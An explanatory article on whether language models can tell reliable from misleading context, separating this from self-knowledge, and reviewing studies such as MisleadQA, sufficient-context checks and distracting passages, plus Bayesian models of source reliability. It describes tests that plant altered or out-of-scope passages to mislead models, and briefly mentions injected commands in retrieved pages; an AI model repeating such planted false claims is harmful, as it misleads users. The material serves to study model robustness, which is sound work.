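# Whether language models can tell reliable from misleading text, and how this differs from knowing when they do not know

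## Two questions behind one answer: do I know this, and should I believe this text?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often receive text along with a question, such as a web page from a search, a document the user pasted in, or an earlier message in the conversation. Researchers call this text the context. Whether the model answers correctly then depends partly on two abilities. Self-knowledge is its ability to tell which questions it can answer correctly from its training alone. Judgement of the text is its ability to tell whether the context should be believed on the question asked.

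Suppose a user asks who sang "I'm Gonna Run Away from You", a soul song that was a hit in Britain in 1971. The singer was Tami Lynn. The model also receives a passage about Lynn in which someone has replaced her name with "Anne Archer" but left everything else unchanged, including her birthplace, New Orleans. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) uses this example to introduce a test made of such altered passages.

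If the model can recall Tami Lynn from its training, good self-knowledge indicates that the recollection is dependable. The model must still decide how to treat the passage, which might be correcting a popular mistake. If the model cannot recall anything about the song, self-knowledge indicates only that it cannot answer unaided, whether the passage is the original or the altered one. Telling the two passages apart requires judging the text, and correctly distrusting the altered passage does not reveal who the singer was.

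The subject here is whether a model believes the claims in a retrieved page. A page can also contain commands, such as an order to ignore the user's request, but whether the model obeys them is a separate question of security. A model could refuse every such command and still repeat the page's false claims.

### Where an answer comes from

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. A token is a word or a fragment of a word. At each step, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns these scores into probabilities, which the model uses to pick the next token. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process until it produces a token that marks the end.

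The model's parameters and the context both shape those probabilities. The parameters are the billions of numbers that training adjusted, and what a model can recall from them without any supplied text is its parametric knowledge. Researchers test this knowledge by removing the context and checking the model's answer, called a closed-book answer. Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Divide-Then-Align*, sample several closed-book answers to a question and count the question as known if the share of correct answers passes a threshold.

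Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the most common way of supplying context automatically. A search step looks for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. This gives the model access to facts that are newer or more obscure than those its training covered. But the search step ranks passages by relevance, not accuracy, as Setiawan points out. The Anne Archer passage is as relevant to the question as the original.

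What a model learned in training and what it reads in its prompt feed into the same probabilities, and the finished sentence doesn't show which one it came from. *Truth for Believable AI* (2026) notes that a model uses the same fluent tone for a fact from training, a guess, and a detail that the user supplied five turns earlier. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, who the president of the United States was. With no context, it answered "Joe Biden". When given a sentence claiming that "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election, it named Oliver Trump, with higher logits than it had given to Biden.

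The closed-book answer in that example was out of date. If the sentence had correctly named Donald Trump, the model should have followed the text instead of its recollection. A disagreement between a text and parametric knowledge, or between two texts, is called a knowledge conflict, and a model can't tell from the conflict alone which side is wrong.

Without instructions to do otherwise, models mostly follow the text they are given. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, placed one plain sentence containing a wrong answer before each of 450 factual questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the sentence in 97.6% to 99.1% of cases. When the prompt told the models to use their own knowledge, the rate ranged from 6% to 71% across the five models in the study. So part of what looks like gullibility is a default to treating the task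 as answering from the text, which is what many prompts that supply a text call for.

### How researchers measure doubt

Confidence is a numerical measure of how sure a model is of an answer. Researchers can compute it from the answer's token probabilities, for instance by averaging their logarithms, or ask the model to state it, as Setiawan does on a scale from 0 to 100.

Calibration is the agreement between confidence and the share of answers that are right. A well-calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers to which it gives a confidence of 80%. A common summary, the expected calibration error, sorts the answers into bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

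ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × | share right in bin m − midpoint of bin m |

where nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and n the number overall. If a model puts 100 answers in the bin from 80% to 90% and gets 60 of them right, that bin has a gap of 25 points. The error is always relative to some set of questions, so a model can be well calibrated on closed-book questions and badly calibrated on questions that come with a false passage.

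Zhou and colleagues tested three open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. They sampled 15 answers to each question with no context, with a true passage and with a misleading one, then selected the questions where a model went from mostly right to mostly wrong after reading the misleading passage. On these questions, the model's uncertainty stayed low or fell further, when ideally it would have risen. Their measure averages only the tokens on which the model was least uncertain, so it could miss uncertainty elsewhere in the answer.

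AUROC measures how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever the score's absolute level. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. A model that gave 99% to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one would have a perfect AUROC and terrible calibration. The same measure works for judging texts, with true and false passages in place of right and wrong answers.

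Some information in a model never reaches its output. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers at each layer, called activations or hidden states. Researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict something from these numbers, such as whether the answer is right, and then test it on new examples. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Zhou and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.591 from Qwen2.5-7B's token probabilities and 0.794 from a probe on the last token of the answer. But with Fanar1-9b, a model built mainly for Arabic, the same kind of probe did worse than the token probabilities on ordinary trivia (0.739 against 0.774).

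A probe tests only what its training labels describe. Zhou and colleagues' labels describe the answer, so testing for judgement of the text would require labels for whether the passage was true. A successful probe also shows only that a simple classifier can read the information from the model's activations. The model may not use that information when it generates text.

Abstention means declining to answer. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) count any response that deliberately withholds a direct answer, whether it admits limited knowledge, expresses uncertainty or calls the question unanswerable. The grading instructions of *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test built on questions that models should decline, also accept a reply that points out a problem in the question. These definitions are sensible, but they group quite different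 reasons under one label, so a model may be credited for abstaining when its reason for doing so was wrong.

### Six situations

Sun and colleagues sort questions by whether the model knows the answer and whether the retrieved passages contain it. Their system as a whole can answer a question if either is true, so "I don't know" is right only when neither is. For LLaMA-3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, this was the case for 1,159 of the 3,610 test questions (about a third) from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries.

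This scheme treats every passage without the right answer alike. A passage that is silent about the singer and a passage that names Anne Archer both fall on the "not contained" side, although they call for different skills. Splitting that side gives missing evidence, where the text contains no answer, and misleading context, where it supports a wrong one, either because it is false or because it is true of something else. For a user who wants the true answer, and not a report of what the text claims, the best responses are these:

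| | The model knows the answer | The model does not know the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable text | Give the answer, which both sources support. Requires little of either judgement. | Take the answer from the text. Requires judgement of the text. |
| Missing evidence | Answer from parametric knowledge and mention that the text does not cover the point. Requires self-knowledge. | Say "I don't know". Requires self-knowledge, and noticing that the text is silent. |
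| Misleading text | Keep the known answer and point out that the text disagrees. Requires both judgements. | Say "I don't know", and that the text is doubtful. Requires judgement of the text, and self-knowledge to avoid guessing a replacement. |

"I don't know" is the right reply in two of the cells. In one, the evidence is missing and neither source has an answer. A model can recognize this by checking whether the text is sufficient, which is a matter of reading comprehension. In the other, the text is misleading but passes that check, because it contains an answer of the right type in the right place. The model has to reject that answer without having its own to compare it with.

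Neither judgement can replace the other. In the right-hand column, the model's self-knowledge is the same in every row, yet it should accept one text and reject another. In the row for missing evidence, the text is the same in both cells, so the model should decide whether to answer or decline based on self-knowledge alone.

In the bottom right-hand cell, a model might detect an oddity in the passage or a conflict with something else it has learned. It might also use information about where the passage came from. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) separates the credibility of a message from that of its source, and divides source credibility into presumed and reputed credibility. Presumed credibility rests on general assumptions about a kind of source, while reputed credibility rests on what third parties report about the source.

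When a model doesn't know an answer, its responses don't always show it. *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (2026) removed the supporting text from 400 items and sampled answers. In 175 cases the answers varied, which is a usable sign of ignorance. In 41 the model consistently gave the same wrong answer, which looks like knowledge to an observer. A model that does this could reject a true passage because it contradicts a false recollection.

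Researchers disagree about what to reward when a model knows the answer but the text is misleading. Setiawan tells the models to use only the supplied context and counts every answer to a misleading passage as a failure, even the correct one, "Tami Lynn". Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, score answers against the real world. A right answer gains a point, a wrong one loses a point and an abstention scores zero, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above one half. Setiawan's rule suits a lawyer who asks what a contract says, but the second rule is better for someone who wants to know who sang the song, because it gives credit for the correct name.

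Models do badly when they know the answer to a question but are given misleading text. In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave six open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters multiple-choice questions that each model had answered correctly without any supporting text. After reading a false passage, the models switched to its wrong answer in 75.4% of cases, even though "insufficient information" was one of the options. Pham Van and Tran asked for open answers instead, and supplied facts from a knowledge graph, a database of linked statements. When the graph contained a wrong answer to questions that Llama-3.1-8B could answer alone, the model was right only about 12% of the time, wrong about 20% of the time, and abstained on the rest. This is safer than the behaviour in *MisleadQA*, but the model still usually failed to give an answer it knew.

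### Why the difference matters in use

In May 2024, a search engine gave users advice to put glue in their pizza sauce and eat a rock every day. Pham Van and Tran trace the advice to a joke in a forum thread and a satirical article, which the system had retrieved and reported faithfully. They add that the underlying model already had the correct information, which is plausible, though they report no test of it. A rule that makes the system abstain when search finds nothing would not have helped, because the search had found the joke and the article.

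Access to a search tool can make a model more likely to answer questions it should decline. Xie and colleagues tested nine models with and without search, on answerable questions and on unanswerable ones, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. With search, average accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the share of unanswerable questions that the models correctly declined fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. Much of that fall came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. None of the others fell by as much as six points, and one improved slightly.

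A developer who tests a RAG system only on searches that fail to find the evidence will overrate it. Setiawan told three small open models, of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, to abstain if the context lacked enough information. When the evidence was missing, they answered at most 1% of the questions. When one of the five supplied passages had been altered, they answered between 13.6% and 74.3%, depending on the model and the set of questions.

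## The ways in which a text can mislead

The altered passages in Setiawan's test mislead because they contain a false name. An entirely true text can also lead a model to a wrong answer, for instance by describing a different year from the one in the question. Whether a text deserves belief on a question depends on four properties that are easy to confuse.

A text is sufficient if it contains a possible answer to the question. It is true if its claims are correct, and applicable if they concern the entity, time and place in the question. A source's reliability is the share of its claims, over many occasions, that are correct.

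One of the questions that Wang and colleagues wrote for *MisleadQA* is about the basic minimum wage in Nebraska on January 1, 1997. The recorded rate was $4.25 an hour, and a year later it was $5.15. Suppose that a labour department publishes tables that are almost always correct, and that a certain forum user is usually wrong about wages. After the first row, each text in this table fails on exactly one property:

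| What fails | The text | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nebraska's minimum wage on January 1, 1997 was $4.25. | Labour department |
| Sufficiency | Nebraska had a state minimum wage on January 1, 1997. | Labour department |
| Truth | Nebraska's minimum wage on January 1, 1997 was $5.15. | Labour department, in a rare misprint |
| Applicability | Nebraska's minimum wage on January 1, 1998 was $5.15. | Labour department |
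| Reliability of the source | Nebraska's minimum wage on January 1, 1997 was $4.25. | Forum user |

The department is still reliable, since one misprint among thousands of entries barely changes its record, and one correct post doesn't make the forum user reliable. A model that judged texts only by their source would do well over many questions but get both of these wrong, accepting the department's $5.15 and rejecting the forum user's $4.25.

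STANAG 2511, a NATO standard, requires military intelligence analysts to grade a source and its information independently. Under the 2003 wording, which Valentina Dragos posted to an online forum, the source gets a letter from A to F and the information a number from 1 to 6. Even a "usually reliable" source, graded B, leaves "some element of doubt in a particular case". The same source can therefore supply one report graded B2, which is probably true, and another graded B6, whose truth the analyst cannot judge.

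The four properties also differ in what a model needs to check them. It can check sufficiency and applicability by comparing the text with the question, provided the text makes clear what it is about. It could not check applicability this way if a web page gave Nebraska's minimum wage as $5.15 without a date. To check truth and reliability, it needs information from elsewhere, such as knowledge of the fact, a second text, or the source's past record.

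### Why a check for sufficiency misses false text

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, gave sufficiency a precise definition. For a question Q and a context C:

C is sufficient for Q if and only if there is an answer A′ that is plausible for Q given the information in C.

"Plausible" means that A′ is the right kind of answer, such as a place when the question asks for a birthplace. A reader may combine facts from the context but may not add missing connections. A context that gives only the birthplace of Bob's mother is insufficient to answer where Bob was born. It becomes sufficient if it adds that his mother is Alice and that all her children were born in New York. A context that leaves several answers possible is also insufficient. "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't establish which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas.

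Sufficiency is a stricter test than relevance. In *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, Rashtchian and Juan (2025) use a question about the laboratory whose room 404 gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage that explains what a 404 error is and what causes it is relevant but insufficient. A passage that places room 404 at CERN, the European physics laboratory, would be sufficient under the definition even if no such room had ever existed.

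Joren and colleagues deliberately allowed for incorrect answers because they wanted a check that a system could run while serving a user, when it has no correct answer for comparison, and results that errors in a benchmark's answer key would not distort. Their automatic rater, Gemini 1.5 Pro with a prompt and one worked example, agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 test cases. The cases were hard because many included text that was closely related to the question but insufficient to answer it. Another method, which received the correct answer and tested whether the context implied it, agreed with the labels on only 82.6%.

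The rater labeled 55.4% of the questions sampled from Musique, a benchmark whose questions require combining several facts, as having insufficient context. Rashtchian and Juan report that the open model Gemma answered 10.2% of questions incorrectly when given no context and 66.1% when given insufficient context. Refusing to answer whenever the context is insufficient would lose many correct answers, however, because leading models of 2024 answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly, often from knowledge stored in their parameters. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence and had the system abstain when the combined score was low. Among the answers the models gave, the share that were correct rose by 2% to 10%.

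None of this helps with the misprint, which differs from the correct Nebraska text in a single number, so the check gives both the same result. Joren and colleagues found this problem in their own data, where in some cases the rater labelled a context sufficient but the grader marked the model's answer wrong because the source disagreed with the answer key.

As a partial exception, the check can flag a context that contains both a false passage and a correct one, because the definition counts contradictory contexts as insufficient. It still doesn't show which passage is false.

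This matters for systems that stop searching once they find sufficient context. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a system for businesses that splits a complex query into parts and searches repeatedly for sufficient context before it answers. If sufficiency were the only test, such a search would stop at a fluent but false passage as readily as at a true one.

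However, a sufficiency check can in principle catch text that fails on applicability, if the model notices the mismatch between the text and the question. A strict reader would call the 1998 text insufficient for a question about 1997, because a wage for 1998 is not a plausible answer.

### True text about something else

Ordinary search supplies plenty of text that is close to the question without answering it. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured how strongly such a passage tempts a model to answer. They told the model to answer from the passage, or to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage contained no answer, and computed:

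distracting effect = 1 − P("NO-RESPONSE" | question, passage)

A score near 1 means the model will almost certainly answer anyway. When the question is when Abraham Lincoln was born, one of the distracting passages gives the birth date of his son Robert. Other passages contain a wrong answer but don't endorse it, for example by calling it a common misconception or saying only that it may be true. A model that picks out the answer and ignores the qualification will answer incorrectly even though nothing in the passage is false.

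Better search tools made this problem worse. Among passages that lacked the answer, those that the search step ranked higher had a stronger distracting effect, and re-ranking the results with a second model raised the average effect among the top five. Amiraz and colleagues suggest that passages that mislead the search step also tend to mislead the model that reads them. They found similar trends in open models from 3 to 70 billion parameters. Their score for the distracting effect counts every answer as a failure to abstain, even a correct one based on what the model learned in training, so they use it only to compare passages for the same question.

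In *TruthTrap*, Shafiei, Saffari and colleagues (2026) gave models hints that were factually correct but misleading, and the models chose the option the hint favoured up to 77% of the time. True text can therefore mislead models, but to find out whether it misleads them as much as false text does, an experimenter has to test both on the same question, with both favouring the same wrong answer. Wang and colleagues point out that earlier studies had not done this.

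### Out-of-scope and false text compared

*MisleadQA* has 959 multiple-choice questions, each with three short texts. For a question about who was prime minister of India on February 10, 2012, the gold text correctly names Manmohan Singh. The out-of-scope text truthfully gives Atal Bihari Vajpayee as prime minister in 2002. The false text gives Vajpayee as prime minister on February 10, 2012. Both misleading texts support the same wrong answer. Wang and colleagues made each false text by changing only the answer in the gold text, so a model can't spot it by its style.

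Four hundred of the questions concern state minimum wages, and their out-of-scope text has the wrong date or the wrong state. Another 367 concern facts that vary with time or place, such as who holds an office. The remaining 192 involve entities that share a name, like the two Adams Townships in Ohio, one with 2,091 people in 2010 and the other with 790. Pairs of human reviewers checked 150 of the finished items against the design, and both reviewers approved all but one.

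Each question has five options: the right answer, the wrong answer that both misleading texts support, two other wrong answers, and "Insufficient information". The models were Qwen3 (8, 14 and 32 billion parameters), Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2-13B. Each model answered every question with no text, with each text alone, and with the gold text next to each misleading text in both orders.

The main results cover only the questions that a model had answered correctly with no text, between 388 and 512 for each model. The restriction is there so that a wrong answer reflects the influence of the text and not simple ignorance. The switch rate is the share of these questions on which the model then chose the wrong answer that the misleading text supported. Averaged over the six models, the percentages were:

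| Text supplied | Right answer | Switched to the supported wrong answer | "Insufficient information" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope text alone | 56.8 | 29.3 | 12.2 |
| False text alone | 17.9 | 75.4 | 6.4 |
| Gold and out-of-scope text | 98.8 | 0.9 | under 0.1 |
| Gold and false text | 77.1 | 21.0 | 1.7 |

The out-of-scope text caused fewer errors than the false text, but the models still no longer answered correctly more than two in five of the questions they had got right before. Adding the gold text almost removed this effect. The out-of-scope text doesn't contradict the gold text, and a model only has to pick the one with the right date, place or name. With the false text, the model has to choose between two contradictory texts that both match the question. The models could have used their own earlier answers to decide, but in about a fifth of cases they followed the false text.

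The order of the texts made a large difference here. The switch rate was 38.1% when the false text came before the gold text and 3.9% when it came after. For out-of-scope text, the rates were 1.4% and 0.5%. RAG systems often list passages by rank, so a false passage at the top could outweigh a correct one below it. But Wang and colleagues placed both texts after the question, so the first text was also closer to the question. Their result doesn't show whether its advantage came from being first or from being closer.

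The averages also cover very different kinds of question. For out-of-scope text, the switch rate was 7.6% on general facts that vary by place and 73.6% on entities that share a name. The type of mismatch may not be the only reason for this difference, because all the shared-name questions came from a single source with its own subject matter and wording.

### Noticing that a text does not apply

A model might follow an out-of-scope text because it overlooks the date or the name. Wang and colleagues tested this on 200 of the questions. In separate requests, they asked each model whether a text concerned the same entity, time and place as the question, whether or not it was true. The models correctly accepted every gold text and 96% of the false ones. They recognized only 62.4% of the out-of-scope texts as not applicable, although the subject was explicit in every one. Gemma-3-12B got 194 of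 the 200 right, while Llama-3.1-8B got only 65.

Models tended to make fewer errors when they recognized the mismatch, but they still made some. On questions where a model had judged the out-of-scope text not applicable, it chose the wrong answer from that text 20.3% of the time on average. OLMo-2-13B raised this average considerably with a rate of 62.3%, while the other five models ranged from 6.9% to 18.8% and averaged about 12%. The models judged the text in one request and answered the question in another, so they may not have noticed the mismatch while answering. This makes the finding weaker evidence than it sounds that a model can know a text is unsuitable and follow it anyway.

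### What an instruction gained and cost

The earlier prompts did not tell the models how to use the texts. Wang and colleagues then repeated the experiment with what they call a context-faithful instruction. They told the models to answer only from evidence that applied to the exact question, not to correct that evidence with outside knowledge, and to choose "Insufficient information" if the applicable evidence was missing or conflicting. Under these rules, a model that receives only the false text about India should answer "Vajpayee".

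With only out-of-scope text, the instruction cut the average switch rate from 29.3% to 15.1%. Most of the remaining switches again came from OLMo-2-13B, which had a rate of 62.6%, while the other five models fell to between 2.5% and 9.6%. But correct answers also fell, from 56.8% to 7.0%, and "Insufficient information" rose from 12.2% to 77.9%. The models had answered these questions correctly without any text, but the instruction ruled out answering from memory. It therefore suits users who want answers drawn strictly from a set of documents, but not users who want a factual question answered even when the documents don't cover it.

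The instruction also lowered accuracy where it shouldn't have. With the gold text alone, the models' accuracy over all 959 questions fell from 98.7% to 91.3%, mostly because the two smaller Qwen3 models dropped to 77.9% and 81.3%. With gold and out-of-scope text together, accuracy fell from 98.8% to 93.8%.

The instruction helped little against false text, since its rules cover applicability and conflict but not truth. With false text alone, the switch rate fell from 75.4% to 69.4%. When the gold text was also present, the switch rate fell from 21.0% to 12.6%, but right answers fell much further, from 77.1% to 42.3%, as the models began declining to answer. Gemma-3-12B chose "Insufficient information" in 99.4% of these conflicts, while Qwen3-32B did so in 7.2%. A developer who looked only at the switch rate, which fell in both cases, would count the instruction as a success against false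 text.

### How far the results reach

Some of the 75.4% probably reflects the same deference to a supplied text that Jeripity Venkata measured, which is reasonable here because the original prompt gave no guidance. The 29.3% for out-of-scope text is lower but is clearer evidence of a mistake, because the 1998 wage is the wrong answer to a question about 1997 whether the user wants the truth or a faithful reading of the text.

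Both rates probably include some questions that the models never knew. A model can pick the right letter by luck, so Wang and colleagues reordered the options on the 200-question sample. Only 62% of the answers that had counted as known were right in all three orders. On these questions, the switch rate averaged 17.6% with out-of-scope text and 57.9% with false text. The stricter rule also changed the mix of questions, so luck may not explain the whole drop.

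OLMo-2-13B also distorts the averages. It followed out-of-scope text in 72.8% of cases, almost as often as false text (76.7%). The other five models followed out-of-scope text in 16.4% to 26.1% of cases, and their average of 20.6% better represents a typical model in the group. Excluding OLMo-2-13B hardly changes the average rate for false text.

The answer format is another limit. The models had to reply with a single letter, and Wang and colleagues switched off the "thinking" mode in which Qwen3 reasons before it answers. A model therefore could not work through the dates, or reply that the text gives the 1998 rate and the 1997 rate was lower. Offering the wrong answer as an option might also make it easier to choose, but models repeat planted answers even when they write their own, as three small models did in Setiawan's test. Of the 2,350 answers they gave after an altered passage, 59.6%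 repeated the planted name, 36.2% were wrong in some other way, and 4.3% were correct.

Each text in *MisleadQA* makes a single claim and states its date, place or subject explicitly. In real documents, such as long web pages, the reader may have to infer which year a figure belongs to. Wang and colleagues therefore think their test may understate how often out-of-scope text misleads in practice.

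They tested no large commercial model. For false text, *When RAG Fails to Equalize* (2026) suggests that size alone doesn't solve the problem. It asked models about public companies and measured how many of their correct answers became wrong after they read a coherent but false passage. On several groups of questions about founding years, GPT-5 lost 60% to 66% of its correct answers and Claude Sonnet 4 lost about 80%. Both models date from 2025, and these figures cover only false text, so they don't measure how often a larger model would follow a true text about the wrong year.

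## How knowledge of the fact and trust in the source should combine

A reader often knows something about a question and something about the source of a text, and has to combine the two to decide what to believe. Philosophers study this as part of the problem of testimony, which is about what people learn from what others tell them. Their formal models give exact answers in simple cases, which provide a standard for judging language models.

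*Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares the two most prominent of these models. The simpler one, which Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann published in 2003, assumes that a reliable source always reports the truth and an unreliable source picks its report at random. The reader doesn't know which kind it is dealing with.

### Updating on a single report

Bovens and Hartmann's basic case is a report on one claim that is either true or false. The same reasoning works for a question with k possible answers, where an unreliable source names each answer with probability 1/k. Before seeing the report, the reader assigns probability r to the source being reliable and probability b to the answer that the source goes on to report.

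The source can give this answer in two ways. It may be reliable and the answer true, with probability rb, or it may be unreliable and pick this answer by chance, with probability (1 − r)/k. The total probability that the source gives this answer is therefore rb + (1 − r)/k.

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, divides the probability of the cases that fit a conclusion by this total. The source is reliable only in the first case, so:

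P(source reliable | report) = rb / (rb + (1 − r)/k)

The answer is true in all of the first case and also in a share b of the second, because an unreliable source is sometimes right by luck. This gives:

P(answer true | report) = b(r + (1 − r)/k) / (rb + (1 − r)/k)

The table applies both formulas to a question with ten possible answers and a source that the reader considers 70% likely to be reliable:

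| Probability of the reported answer before reading (b) | Probability of the answer after reading | Trust in the source after reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | above 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| 0.005 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

In the second row, the reader has no knowledge and considers all ten answers equally likely. It should believe the report with probability 0.73, which is the source's overall accuracy, including lucky guesses. Trust in the source stays at 0.70 because the reader has nothing to check the report against. In the last two rows, the reader had reason to doubt the answer, so the report also lowers its trust in the source.

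Trust falls only when b is below 1/k, so a low probability alone doesn't discredit a source. *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability* (McGrew, 2025) makes this point with a fair lottery. In a draw with a million tickets, each number has a one in a million chance of winning, yet a newspaper that prints the winning number loses no credibility. The number is improbable only because there are many alternatives, so b equals 1/k.

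McGrew also points out that a report can strongly support its content while damaging the credibility of the person who made it. In the last row, for example, the answer's probability rises more than twentyfold, from 0.005 to 0.11, but the reader should still disbelieve it. In every row, the report multiplies the odds of the answer by the same factor, about 24. The results differ only because the readers started from different odds.

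### When to give up a remembered answer

Now suppose the reader favours an answer of its own and gives each of the other nine the same probability, b. If b is 0.05, its own answer starts at 55%. After the report, its own answer falls to 25% and the reported answer rises to 56%, so the reader should switch. If b is 0.005, its own answer starts at 95.5% and falls only to 86%, so the reader should keep it.

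The reader should go with whichever is more likely to be right, its own answer or the source's. It should therefore switch to the source when its confidence in its own answer falls below the source's accuracy, here 73%. Researchers who want language models to weigh text and memory this way call the goal situated faithfulness.

This rule works only if the reader's confidence is well calibrated. A model that is 95% sure of answers that are right 60% of the time will reject this source when it should follow it, even if it starts with a perfect estimate of the source's reliability. It will then also conclude from the disagreement that the source is unreliable. Although r and b are separate inputs, a mistake in either one affects the conclusions about both the answer and the source.

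### What a reader without knowledge can use

If a model has no information about who sang "I'm Gonna Run Away from You", the formulas give the same result for the passage that names Tami Lynn and the altered one that names Anne Archer. To tell them apart, the model needs either another text or a cue about the source, which changes r.

Suppose there are ten possible singers, and the passage naming Archer comes from a source with r = 0.7. A second, independent passage names Lynn and comes from a source with r = 0.9. The probability that the singer is Lynn is then 74%, and the probability that it is Archer is 20%. Trust in the first source falls from 70% to 19%, even though the reader knew nothing about the song beforehand.

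Agreement between sources can be just as informative. In the last row of the table, one report of a very unlikely answer brought its probability to 11% and trust in the source to 10%. If a second, independent source with the same r gives the same answer, its probability rises to 75% and trust in the first source recovers to 72%, because two sources guessing at random would rarely give the same unlikely answer. In the chapter *Testimony* (2003), Bovens and Hartmann discuss a stronger effect, in which agreement on a less plausible report can inspire more confidence than agreement on a more plausible one. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch tested how people revise their trust in such situations and found support for Bovens and Hartmann's account.

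The calculation is valid only if the sources are independent. If the second web page copied its answer from the first, it adds no evidence, and a reader who counts both will be far too confident.

### Sources that are biased or lie

Merdes and colleagues acknowledge that real sources do not typically answer at random, but they defend the assumption as a minimal model for a reader who knows little about how an unreliable source arrives at its claims. A reader who knows more can replace 1/k in the formulas with the chance that an unreliable source would give this particular answer.

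Suppose a shop's website calls the shop's own brand the best of ten. An unreliable shop would make this claim with probability 1, whether or not it was true. If the reader has no opinion about the brands and r, the initial trust in the shop, is 0.7, the probability that the claim is true rises only from 10% to 27%, and trust in the shop falls from 70% to 19%. The reader can discount the claim by knowing what the shop stands to gain, without knowing anything about the brands.

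Erik Olsson's model, the other one that Merdes and colleagues examine, also allows for liars. It puts reliability on a scale from 0, for a source that always reports the opposite of the truth, to 1, for a source that is always right. A source at 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The reader spreads its probability over the whole scale, and M is the average. For a claim that is either true or false:

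P(claim true | report) = Mb / (Mb + (1 − M)(1 − b))

When M is below 0.5, the report makes the claim less likely. A single implausible claim can push M that low. Suppose a reader has no opinion about the source, so every reliability is equally likely and M is 0.5. If the source then asserts something the reader considers 10% likely, M falls to 0.37, and the reader will treat the source's next claim as evidence for the opposite.

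Merdes and colleagues find it troubling that a reader's starting opinions can determine whether a report counts for or against a claim. A language model with a false recollection could distrust a source for correcting it, then trust that source even less after later corrections. Merdes and colleagues conclude that neither of the two models they compare solves the problem of learning from testimony while also learning which sources to trust.

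People seem to revise their beliefs about both a claim and its source. In Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, some participants read unexpected claims such as "One of the best remedies against a severe cough is valium", while others read a more expected remedy, plenty to drink. The speaker was either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict. Participants gave more weight to claims from the more reliable speakers and lowered their opinion of a speaker who made an unexpected claim.

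### Epistemic vigilance

Psychologists draw a similar distinction. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue that humans have mental mechanisms that protect them from being misinformed by others. Some are directed at the source and help people decide whom to believe, while others are directed at the content and help them decide what to believe. In the formulas, r comes from vigilance toward the source and b from vigilance toward the content.

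A reliable informant must be competent and benevolent, meaning that she has genuine information and intends to share it. Both can vary with the topic and the situation. Sperber and colleagues give the example of Joan, whom we can generally trust about Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. Even three-year-olds make this kind of judgement, preferring informants who have been accurate in the past.

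Sperber and colleagues argue that vigilance is compatible with trust and opposed only to blind trust. They compare it to walking down a crowded street, where people can walk among strangers without fear of collision only because everyone pays some attention to everyone else. A vigilant reader could therefore accept nearly everything it reads, as long as it would notice when something was wrong.

Some psychologists believe that people initially accept whatever they are told. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues showed participants made-up statements about Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that the statement was true or false. Participants who were distracted during the signal tended to remember statements labeled false as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that participants had no reason to care what a Monishna is. They cite a later experiment in which participants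 did not automatically accept statements such as "Patrick is a good father", where learning that the statement was false would matter.

*Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) applies the distinction to language models and describes vigilance toward content as checking whether a claim is internally consistent. The simple formulas leave out internal consistency, but a reader with no opinion about the answer and no information about the source can still notice that a passage contradicts itself.

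### When the remembered answer is out of date

The switching rule suggests that a language model should keep a remembered answer whenever its confidence in that answer is high. This policy fails for facts that have changed since the model's training. Excellent evidence in the training data may have justified a model's confidence that the baseball player Juan Soto played for a certain team, but he may have changed teams by the time a user asks.

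In *When Facts Change*, Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar (2026) used Wikidata, a public database, to collect 2,380 facts that changed in 2025 and a similar number of stable facts, such as birthplaces. They tested open models with about 4 to 120 billion parameters, nearly all with training data that ended before 2025. Without supplied text, the models correctly answered 34% to 57% of the questions about stable facts but only 4% to 12% of those about changed facts. Relying on memory would therefore have failed for nearly nine in ten changed facts, even with the best model.

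A better policy would lower the model's confidence in a fact according to how likely the fact is to have changed, which Wallat and colleagues call its mutability. A player's birthplace cannot change, so the model's confidence in it should stay the same. But suppose the model was 95.5% sure of his team when its training data ended, and there is a 42% chance that he has moved since. Its confidence should now be about 55%, which takes it from the last row of the earlier table to the row above, where it should follow the text.

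However, mutability can't show that the new text is true. A passage that correctly says Soto joined the New York Mets and one that falsely says he joined the Chicago White Sox both describe a plausible change. Even after the model lowers its confidence in the old answer, it needs other evidence to judge whether the text is true.

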